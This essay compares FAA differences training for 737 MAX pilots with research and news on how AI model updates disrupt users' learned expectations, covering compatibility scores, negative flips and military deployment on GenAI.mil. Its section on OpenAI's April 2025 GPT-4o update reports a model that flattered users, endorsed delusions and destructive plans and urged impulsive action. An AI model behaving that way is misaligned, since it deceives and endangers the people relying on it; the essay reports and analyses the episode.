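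The board concluded that pilots need ground training on how the new system works, what it displays and how the checklists differ between airplanes with and without it. It found Level A training sufficient, so a bulletin can provide it.

These conclusions come from a draft of Revision 22 of the FAA's 737 report. By 17 November 2026, the FAA's website no longer listed the 737 draft as open for comment. It did list *FSBR CE-525 Rev 11, Textron Aviation Inc. 525, 525A, 525B, 525C* (2026), a report on business jets. The final wording of the 737 report is unconfirmed, so the FAA may have changed the training level or its explanation.

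### Whether Level A is enough

There is a good case for Level A when a pilot moves to an airplane with the new system. The monitors work even if the pilot has never heard of them. A pilot who skipped the bulletin and then had a vane fail would see an alert identifying the faulty side instead of a shaking control column and conflicting speeds. This fits one of the FAA's situations for Level A, a difference that is obvious once pointed out. A pilot who forgot about the switch would have to put up with the shaker, as on the older airplane. All MAX crews must still take the special simulator training.

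The other criteria fit less well. Level A suits changes with "minor or no procedural changes", but the FAA's table marks both the new alert and the switches as changes to procedure. These changes could still count as minor, since the alert mostly saves work. The draft also lists the system among subjects that need "special emphasis", which is harder to reconcile with Level A because the FAA's description of Level B includes "Issues need emphasis."

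The switch is a more practical concern because it turns off a stall warning. A pilot who remembers the switch but forgets when to use it could silence a genuine warning. The message on the display reduces this risk, but it appears only after the pilot has acted. Level A is defensible for the monitors and the alert, but training for the switch should include at least a short Level B test on when to leave the warning on.

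### Moving back to an older airplane

A pilot who is used to "AOA FAIL" and goes back to a MAX without the new system might take the message's absence to mean that both vanes are working. The older MAX has an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but the crew still has to find out which instruments to trust while the stick shaker runs. The pilot may also look for a switch that the older MAX does not have.

The FSB did not evaluate this move. The FAA's draft refers pilots of airplanes without the system to the special MAX training that followed the crashes. Yet the draft also includes a differences table for moving from the 737-10 to the 737-8, which the board validated in June 2026. The table rates the loss of both the alert and the switches as Level A. The board may have reached that rating by analysis alone, but the draft does not explain how it fits with the statement that nobody evaluated the move.

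The FAA has been more careful about such losses before, requiring more training for pilots who lose the NG's newer displays than for those who gain them. By that reasoning, the loss of the angle-of-attack alert and the switches should have been tested separately.

Many pilots will probably make this move repeatedly over the next few years. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a December 2025 notice to airlines, sets out the deadlines for US-registered airplanes. Every new MAX must have the system from October 2027, and nobody may fly a MAX without it from October 2029. Boeing has to pay for the changes. Until the 2029 deadline, an airline can assign a pilot to an equipped MAX and an unequipped one on the same day. The requirement does not cover the NG, so airlines that fly both generations may have mixed fleets for much longer.

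The existing simulator training offers some protection, because crews must practice with a falsely high angle-of-attack reading at least once every three years. But in a simulator with the new monitors, the software should catch the false reading before the crew has to deal with conflicting displays, so the pilots would get little practice for the older airplane. Airlines can avoid this problem by using an NG simulator, which the FAA allows for this recurrent training.

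Pilots can also return to an older version because the new one has faults. In the fall of 2026, US airlines were avoiding Boeing's latest flight management software for the 737 MAX because of several bugs, according to *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026). Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported that Boeing installed earlier software to keep delivering airplanes. The FAA later decided that one fault, which affected automated navigation during certain missed approaches, was not a safety concern. The FAA's Level A provision for pilots moving from software version U13 to U14 does not cover pilots who have to go back.

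## Experiments with people whose AI model is updated

The FAA has pilots fly a changed aircraft before any training on it, to see whether their old habits still work. A few researchers have run similar tests with AI, in which they let people get used to a model, change it, and measure how well the people do afterward. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that switching to a more accurate model could make the person and the model perform worse together. They studied classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, before most people had used a language model.

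### How a more accurate model can do harm

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter paper by the same researchers that year, describes a doctor who uses a classifier to predict which patients will soon be back in the hospital. The classifier is 95 percent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these mistakes, so she accepts some predictions that are now wrong.

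A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. A user handles 100 cases. She accepts the old model's answer on 80 of them, and it is always right. The model is wrong on the other 20, so she works those out herself and gets 90 percent of them, or 18, right. Together they get 98 right.

The new model is right on 90 of the 100 cases, up from 80, but 8 of its 10 errors are among the 80 cases that she accepts without checking. If she keeps her habits, she will be right on 72 of those 80 cases and 18 of the other 20, so her total falls to 90.

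| Model | What the user checks | Cases checked | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | The 20 cases the old model gets wrong | 20 | 98 |
| New | The same 20 cases | 20 | 90 |
| New | Nothing | 0 | 90 |
| New | Everything | 100 | 90 |
| New | A group of 16 cases that includes the 8 errors she would have accepted | 16 | 96.4 |
| New | Only the 10 cases the new model gets wrong | 10 | 99 |

Becoming more suspicious in general does not help her. She and the new model are each right 90 percent of the time, so checking everything gives the same total as checking nothing. To recover the loss, she has to learn where the new errors are. A rough idea is enough to recover most of it. For example, if all 8 errors concern patients over 80, she can start checking those patients. With perfect knowledge she would do slightly better than she did with the old model.

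Her distrust is also out of date, as the Kegworth captain's distrust of the vibration gauge was. The new model is right on 18 of the 20 cases she still checks, so she gains nothing by checking all of them herself.

### A game with a partner called Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect on paid online workers, who judged whether boxes were defective with help from an AI called Marvin. For each box, the worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or use a "compute" option, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

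The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so nobody could become good at sorting boxes. Players could only learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as those that were blue and square. They had to learn this to make money, because Marvin was right 80 percent of the time and a player who accepted every answer would break even on average.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some players, the update introduced no new errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For other players, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right.

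Scores improved after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Their scores dropped, then settled within a few dozen rounds as they learned the new pattern. Conditions for learning were ideal because the game showed players the result of every decision immediately.

The payoffs also made it hard for players to benefit from an incompatible update. A player who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that adds up to 15 cents, less than the penalty for accepting one wrong answer. The researchers chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. If the penalty were smaller, or if people used the new model for much longer, the same update could be worth the disruption.

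### The compatibility score

In software engineering, a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users' expectations, and measure how well an update preserves the old model's correct answers:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model got right

A score of 1 means the update added no errors. In the example with 100 cases, the score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.9. An individual user cares only about new errors in cases where she trusts the model, but a developer with many users cannot track which cases those are for each user, so the score counts all the old model's correct answers.

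To see how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then new versions on 5,000. Using three datasets, the classifiers predicted whether a convict would commit another crime, whether a borrower would default, and whether a patient would die in the hospital. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

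| Dataset | Type of classifier | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
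| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version performed better than the old one, but each got wrong between 24 and 60 percent of the cases the old version had gotten right. These updates were extreme, since the new versions were trained on 25 times as much data, and the weakest old classifier was not much better than guessing. Some of the lost answers were probably correct only by chance, so no user would have learned to rely on them.

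### Training the model to keep its old successes

Developers train a classifier by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Ordinary loss ignores what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty that they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

For each training case, the dissonance equals the ordinary loss if the old model was right, and zero if it was wrong. An error therefore counts 1 + λ times as much on a case the old model got right as on one it got wrong. A higher λ produces a more compatible model.

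On all three datasets, the first improvements in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but further ones reduced it more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

The alternative is to retrain the user, as aviation does. Bansal and colleagues consider this complementary but often impractical. Developers may update a model too often for experts to keep retraining, and one update can change the model's behavior in many cases. They also think it is often impossible to summarize the changes in a form people can understand. An aircraft manufacturer can list a new switch or a changed limit, but a retrained classifier may have thousands of small changes with no obvious pattern.

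### Negative flips in language models

Researchers who work on language models usually measure compatibility by counting negative flips, or new errors. *FlipGuard* (2024) presents a way to reduce flips when developers train a model on people's preferences, and it traces the term to a 2021 paper on image classification. Some researchers report flips as a share of all cases and others as a share of the cases the old model got right. The 8 new errors in the worked example are 8 percent by the first measure and 10 percent by the second.

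An update can change many of a model's answers while its overall accuracy barely moves. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) compared versions of small open models after training each for the same task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.7 percent with Llama 1 to 72.9 percent with Llama 2. But 10.3 percent of all answers changed from right to wrong, and slightly more changed from wrong to right. A user who had learned which questions Llama 1 answered correctly would have found Llama 2 wrong on about one in seven of them.

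They also point out that flips don't capture a change from one wrong answer to another. The score stays the same, but a user who had learned to recognize and work around the old mistake has to start again.

More recent models still have the problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested successive versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama on rating, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. The prompts stayed the same across versions, and the ratings were compared with human judgments. One prompt asked for a grade directly, while the other had the model grade the passage against a fixed set of questions.

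| Update | Prompt | Accuracy on the 2019 and 2020 test sets | Negative flips, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 56% to 36%, and 60% to 39% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Questions | 39% to 45%, and 50% to 51% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct | 47% to 54%, and 59% to 62% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45% to 47%, and 52% to 51% | 2.3% |
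| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Direct | 23% to 36%, and 24% to 41% | 6.7% |

The 28.0 percent must be a share of all cases. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments, but accuracy fell too far for that. GPT-5 Mini therefore misjudged almost half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

The same update improved results with one prompt and worsened them with the other. People who use language models for work often refine a prompt over weeks until it suits their current model, so an update can make both the prompt and their expectations outdated. If they were told only that the new model is better, they would not know which of their prompts still work.

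Going back to an older version also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. This happened in 6.7 percent of cases in the move from Llama 3 to 3.1 and in 21.8 percent in the reverse move, mostly because Llama 3.1 was more accurate and so had more correct answers to lose.

Some changes affect the form of an answer rather than its accuracy. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version added explanations when asked only for code, and another wrapped its output in extra data that the user's program might not expect. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and the researchers thought an unannounced change might be the cause. A language model can give different answers to the same request without being updated, so one failure is weak evidence of an update.

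### Preventing and predicting flips

Echterhoff and colleagues extended compatible training to language models. They trained a small set of extra weights, called a compatibility adapter, on top of the new model. When the adapted model predicted the next piece of text correctly, they trained it to match the new model, and when it was wrong, they trained it to match the old one.

This method reduced the flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag by about 40 percent and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent. The benefit was much smaller when the new model was far better than the old one, and flips on the same test increased slightly in an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. The method requires access to both models' weights, so an organization that rents a model from a commercial provider would depend on the provider to apply it.

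If developers cannot prevent flips, they might still warn users about the answers most likely to have changed for the worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a signal that would identify these answers in six updates of small open models. One candidate was low confidence in the new model. They tested it on a hard multiple-choice test, using questions that the old model had got right. When they compared a flipped answer with one that had not flipped, the new model was less confident in the flipped answer 82 to 85 percent of the time.

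But users usually don't know which questions the old model got right. Across all questions, the figure fell to between 59 and 63 percent, not far above chance. Other signals worked better for code and difficult mathematics, but none worked best for every task and update. Flips weren't simply the questions that were hard for the old model. The old model's confidence was a fairly good guide on multiple-choice questions but a poor one on code.

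Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a test of 164 programming problems. Users therefore cannot yet count on software to identify the answers that an update has broken.

### People whose assistant became better or worse

In Bansal's game, players found out at once whether Marvin had been right. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) gave participants no such feedback in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They had 300 people identify shapes or animals with a simulated AI whose accuracy was high at first, then low, then high again. Some items were familiar, such as a cat or a circle, and others were unfamiliar, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a shape the researchers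 had invented.

When the AI began to misidentify familiar items, people also relied on it less for unfamiliar ones. After its accuracy recovered, their trust recovered only partly unless the researchers gave them another reason to trust it.

A user can sensibly test an updated language model on questions from her own field, where she can judge the answers. This works if the update has affected familiar and unfamiliar subjects alike, but if all the new errors are in subjects she doesn't know, the test will falsely reassure her.

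People do even worse when they can't judge any of the answers. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback after each conversation with an assistant and learned to rely on it according to its record. In the second, 128 people had the same conversations without feedback. Both helpful and unhelpful assistants moved people's confidence toward the assistant's position by an average of 43 to 46 percentage points, and repeated use made no difference. These assistants did not change midway, but the result suggests that more experience with an updated model won't correct old expectations unless users find out when it is wrong.

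Feedback at work is often rare or late. In the worked example, the new model makes 8 errors per 100 cases that the user would accept. If she learned the true answer in only one case in 20, chosen at random, she would discover such an error about once every 250 cases. She would need to discover several more errors to see what they had in common.

### Whether a notice helps

Pareek and colleagues also tested what to tell people when an AI improves after a period of poor accuracy. Before the accuracy recovered, some participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, or a notice that the developers had updated the model. The notice raised trust the most, to above its original level. Participants who saw no message trusted the AI less, even though its accuracy was the same.

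This is useful if the update is an improvement, as it was in the experiment. But the notice contained no information about what had changed, so it probably worked because people assume that updates make things better. The same notice before a bad update might raise trust when it should fall, although the researchers did not test this.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested more informative ways to present an update. The 280 participants, who were not recruited for expertise, corrected a computer agent that collected colored balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software proposed a new version of the agent. Most participants watched the old and new versions play side by side and then chose one. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

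One group watched both versions on the board where they had just given corrections. Another group watched them on a board chosen because the two versions' scores differed most there. When the update had made the agent worse overall, 72.7 percent of the people who saw the contrasting board made the right choice. Despite the warning, only 42.0 percent of those who saw the familiar board did, which is less than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

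The familiar board did help people judge whether the agent had improved on that board. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so a user survey would not have shown which one worked.

A fourth group received only a notice that the agent had been updated. Its members couldn't choose between versions, so the experiment can't show how well a notice alone would have helped them choose. It does show that a good demonstration can help more than a general warning. The demonstration should concentrate on the cases where the versions differ most, including those where the new one is worse. This was easy to arrange in a game with a fixed scoring system, but for a language model, someone would first have to find those cases and decide which answers were better.

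### No evidence from trained professionals

None of the studies cited here tested trained professionals doing their own work, and none replaced one language model with another after people had gotten used to the first. Bansal's team deliberately ruled out expertise to isolate what people learned about the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) studied how people decide when to hand a task to an AI, but kept the AI's accuracy fixed for each kind of task and left changing accuracy to future work.

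It's hard to predict whether professionals would adjust faster. A doctor or an intelligence analyst can recognize some wrong answers without outside feedback, as Pareek's participants could with familiar animals. But professionals may also have used the old model for thousands of cases and have little time to check answers, which would make their habits harder to change. Some of the 737-300 pilots whom Sarter and Woods surveyed were still surprised by the automation despite long experience. A direct test would be to give professionals a model for several weeks, replace it without changing the screen, and count how many of the new errors they accept with and without training on the differences.

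## Language-model updates in public and military use

AI companies regularly replace models that people have gotten used to. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later described the change in detail.

### A flattering update, April 2025

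OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Within a year, it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. In part of the training for such an update, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate the answers, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

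For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as a model pursuing human approval by producing answers that evaluators prefer but that are no better. OpenAI thought the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

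Users had little warning. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed improvements to memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive". Chief executive Sam Altman posted that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Neowin (2025) reported that the company gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify.

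OpenAI later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's post, but a user who read everything OpenAI published that day would have learned only that the model was better. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, a notice of an update without any details raised people's trust.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
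|---|---|
| Thursday, 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday, 25 April | Completed it and published the release note |
| Sunday, 27 April | Concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and changed its standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, 29 April | Announced the reversal |
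| Friday, 2 May | Published its longer account |

Users quickly noticed the problem. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI said the model could also reinforce doubts, fuel anger and urge people to act on impulse.

A user who submitted an obviously bad idea could see that the praise was wrong, but one with a plausible business plan could not tell this way and probably enjoyed the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so someone was bound to submit an obviously bad idea and notice the problem. An organization with a few hundred users could not count on discovering such a problem within a weekend.

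### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the complete update before releasing it, in four ways:

- *Offline evaluations* run the model on fixed sets of questions. These generally looked good.
- *Spot checks* let experienced staff talk to the model. Some thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though none of them specifically flagged sycophancy.
- *Safety evaluations* can stop a release, but they concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
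- *A/B tests* give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's required pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. The update had good test results, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI chose to release it and later called this "the wrong call".

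The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the fault because it measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so a more flattering model can be mistaken for a more helpful one. A flattered user may be satisfied with a bad answer, while a pilot in an FAA test flight usually knows when a maneuver has gone badly.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when metrics looked good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to invite some users to try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The episode is good evidence that a developer can miss a change in behavior that users soon notice. It is weak evidence about how much harm such a change does, because OpenAI's account gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people acted on its advice.

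### GPT-5 and the loss of familiar models, August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT. TechRound listed eight of them, including GPT-4o and o3, which worked through problems at length before answering. Altman had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess".

OpenAI replaced it with a router, software that examines each request and selects a model to handle it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) describes the router as choosing between a reasoning model and a faster, less capable one. Paying users could still select the reasoning model manually.

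Users reacted angrily. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that some people mourned models they had treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Developers complained of worse performance, and many users disliked having less control. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that complaints quickly filled an online question session with Altman. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the router.

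Some of these complaints had causes other than trouble relearning a tool. Some users had lost a companion, which no training course would replace. Others were disappointed after heavy publicity. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that earlier generations had each brought a massive jump and this one had not. The complaints came from people who chose to complain, so they cannot be used to estimate how many users simply carried on.

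The router made it harder for users to learn what GPT-5 could do. Airline pilots told Sarter and Woods about automation that changed mode without a command, and the router can similarly switch between a fast model and a reasoning model from one question to the next. A user who gets a careless answer from the fast model may conclude that GPT-5 is bad at the subject, when the reasoning model would have answered well.

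Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes split a single request between models and combined answers that did not quite agree. OpenAI had described the router in its launch post and listed the individual models in its system card, a developer's report on a major release and its safety testing. Both were public, but users could not learn from either one which model had written a particular answer.

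OpenAI handled GPT-4o's second removal better. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. That May, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

### What version notes contained in 2026

OpenAI's release notes have become more informative. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that they tended to prefer a new version of GPT-4o, but that it could not describe exactly how the answers differed because measuring and explaining such changes was still a research problem. That November, it announced only that GPT-4o mini had been updated. By 2026, most entries described the change in a sentence or two.

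| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast everyday model | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | More accurate, with fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
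| 11 March | Removal of the GPT-5.1 models | Existing conversations continue on a newer model |
| 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers |
| 28 May | Update to GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, without the separate "canvas" workspace |

These notes are useful and take only a few seconds to read, but they mostly list improvements. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, warning of occasional drops in audio quality. None of the table's five notes on Instant models includes a similar warning, although OpenAI may publish limitations elsewhere.

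The 3 March note shows why a description of an improvement may not be enough. Suppose an analyst has learned to check an answer whenever the model adds a caveat. If the new version adds fewer caveats, she will check fewer answers. This is fine if the missing caveats were all unnecessary, but she cannot tell from the note whether some wrong answers now lack one. The missing "AOA DISAGREE" message on early MAX airplanes posed a similar problem.

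When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, the model changed in the middle of people's work. A user who returned to an old conversation saw the same text, but a different model would write the next answer. OpenAI published which new model would replace each old one. A careful user could have looked this up and repeated a few earlier questions, but only if she knew about the switch.

OpenAI also changed one setting by accident. GPT-5.2 Thinking let users choose how long the model worked on a question before answering. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced that time for two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It unintentionally reduced the time for a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more depth and accuracy. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later.

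A list of intended changes could not have warned users about the shorter time, because OpenAI had not meant to make that change. The FAA's training staff similarly missed Boeing's expansion of MCAS, although Boeing made that change deliberately. OpenAI did not publish any measure of how the shorter time affected accuracy.

Some announcements include a measured difference between versions. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that, in evaluations by outside experts, o3 made 20 percent fewer major errors than its predecessor, o1, on difficult, real-world tasks. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the figure does not show how many of o3's errors were negative flips, meaning errors on tasks that o1 had handled correctly.

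Software developers can get more control over model changes than people who use the chat window. OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o reached developers first under a label that always pointed to the newest version, so software using that label switched models automatically. The company planned to add the improvements later to a dated model, one with a date in its name. Developers who choose a dated model can test the next one before switching. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the model version behind one of its offerings. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to developers.

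### Requests that go to a different model

A user can also be given a different model without a new release. From March 2026, paying customers who used up their allowance for GPT-5.4 Thinking continued on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the model menu. That fall, OpenAI noted that some subscribers might see one GPT-6.1 model in their default presets while others saw another. Two colleagues comparing results could therefore have been using different models without choosing to.

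Other switches depend on what the user writes. In 2025 OpenAI began sending parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. That October it started sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead, after training that model to respond equally well and more quickly. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

Disclosure on request informs only people who already suspect a switch. Someone in distress is unlikely to ask which model is answering. If the replacement is as good as OpenAI found it to be, they may not need to know.

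The case for telling users that a different model is answering is stronger when that model is less capable. Anthropic, another AI company, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some requests to a less capable model. This is reasonable because the weaker model can still help with innocent requests that resemble dangerous ones. But a user who doesn't know about the switch will attribute the poorer answer to Fable 5 and may stop using it for work that it does well. Telling her about the switch lets her reword the request or take it to a colleague.

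A label beside the answer would be better than telling users only when they ask, though some would miss it, as the Asiana 214 crew missed the word "HOLD" on their displays. A notice that interrupts users only when the switch could affect the answer would probably work better than a permanent one.

### The models on GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil, its own portal for commercial language models. The site is available to the department's more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and it handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

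| Product | Original plan | On GenAI.mil from |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini for Government | First product at launch | 9 December 2025 |
| Starshield AI's Grok for Government | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil | Early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | To follow Gemini | Dropped after a dispute |

The two additions in August came later than expected. Grant, in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*, had named Grok as the likely next addition, and Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*, had reported an early July date for ChatGPT. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, wrote that ChatGPT was added after months of security testing. Such testing protects the department's data, but it does not measure how a model's answers will affect people used to another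 model.

GenAI.mil had more than one million users by February 2026 (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and almost 1.7 million by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Most of these people had therefore learned the portal with Gemini, before it offered any other model.

Differences between the products could mislead users. At launch, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promoted Gemini as reliable because it checks its answers against Google Search. ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability", according to a person familiar with OpenAI's work quoted in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). It gives detailed citations and can take in new information when someone refreshes it. The name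 suggests that it does not search the live web. If so, an officer who has learned to trust Gemini on the day's news could get an older answer with citations from ChatGPT Mil.

Grok also lets users choose a mode, which the Department of War lists as Auto, Fast and Expert. A user who leaves Grok on Fast but expects the more careful answers of Expert has made a mode error.

The Department of War advertises ChatGPT Mil as bringing "a familiar commercial experience" into its secure system. That familiarity will help people start using it, but it also makes differences from the public version easier to miss. DefenseScoop's source said that ChatGPT Mil was running GPT-5.4 Terra at launch and would soon offer GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI had begun offering the public another GPT-5.6 model, Sol, on 9 July. A logistics planner could therefore have used a newer model at home than at work, with much the same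 tools in both.

### Thirty days to field a new model

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). He made this a primary criterion for buying models, writing that "the Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old."

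ChatGPT Mil did not meet that 30-day standard when it launched. GPT-5.4 had first reached ChatGPT on 5 March, almost six months earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for 53 days. The comparison is approximate because the Terra models may have been released on different days from the models in OpenAI's notes.

The rule has a reasonable basis. Newer models often make fewer mistakes, and staff using an older one have to deal with its mistakes every day. A regular schedule could also make retraining easier, since units would know when to expect a change. Much of the work on GenAI.mil is far less dangerous than flying an airliner. The department lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses for ChatGPT Mil, and somebody will normally read a draft memo before an error in it does any harm.

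The strategy covers combat as well as paperwork. It calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons", and one of its projects would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It requires officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

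The strategy does provide for feedback. It calls for giving users the tools, collecting their responses within days, and measuring how much they use each system and how it affects their missions. This could expose a broken workflow quickly. The usage figures need care, though, because a model may be popular with staff officers for praising their plans, just as OpenAI's flattering update did well with the people who tried it.

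The strategy does not require users to be retrained when a model changes, or to be told what is different. Its section on talent covers hiring and developing specialists. The FAA's airline rules, by contrast, make the full training course the default, so a shorter one has to be justified.

### What training military users received

Staff learned about GenAI.mil abruptly. According to Joint Base San Antonio, posters around the Pentagon and an email from Hegseth reassured employees who doubted the new tool was genuine. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes the email, in which Hegseth told every member of the department to "log in, learn it" and start using it in their work immediately.

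The department offered free training from the start. It described the sessions as building confidence in using AI and teaching people to realize its full potential. When ChatGPT and Grok became available, Lopez reported free live and on-demand courses for each.

Courses for each platform make sense, because someone who knows Gemini can learn what is different about Grok. But a platform keeps its name when the model inside it changes. Lopez does not mention a model version in connection with the courses, and none appears in the department's launch announcements for Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. A certificate for ChatGPT Mil could therefore look just as valid after a move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, so it would be closer to a type rating than to differences training.

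Training that builds confidence suits a beginner who is afraid of the tool, but it could do harm for an experienced user facing an update unless it also covers where the new model does worse. Asiana's simulator demonstration of the 777's low-speed protection similarly left out the conditions in which that protection does not engage.

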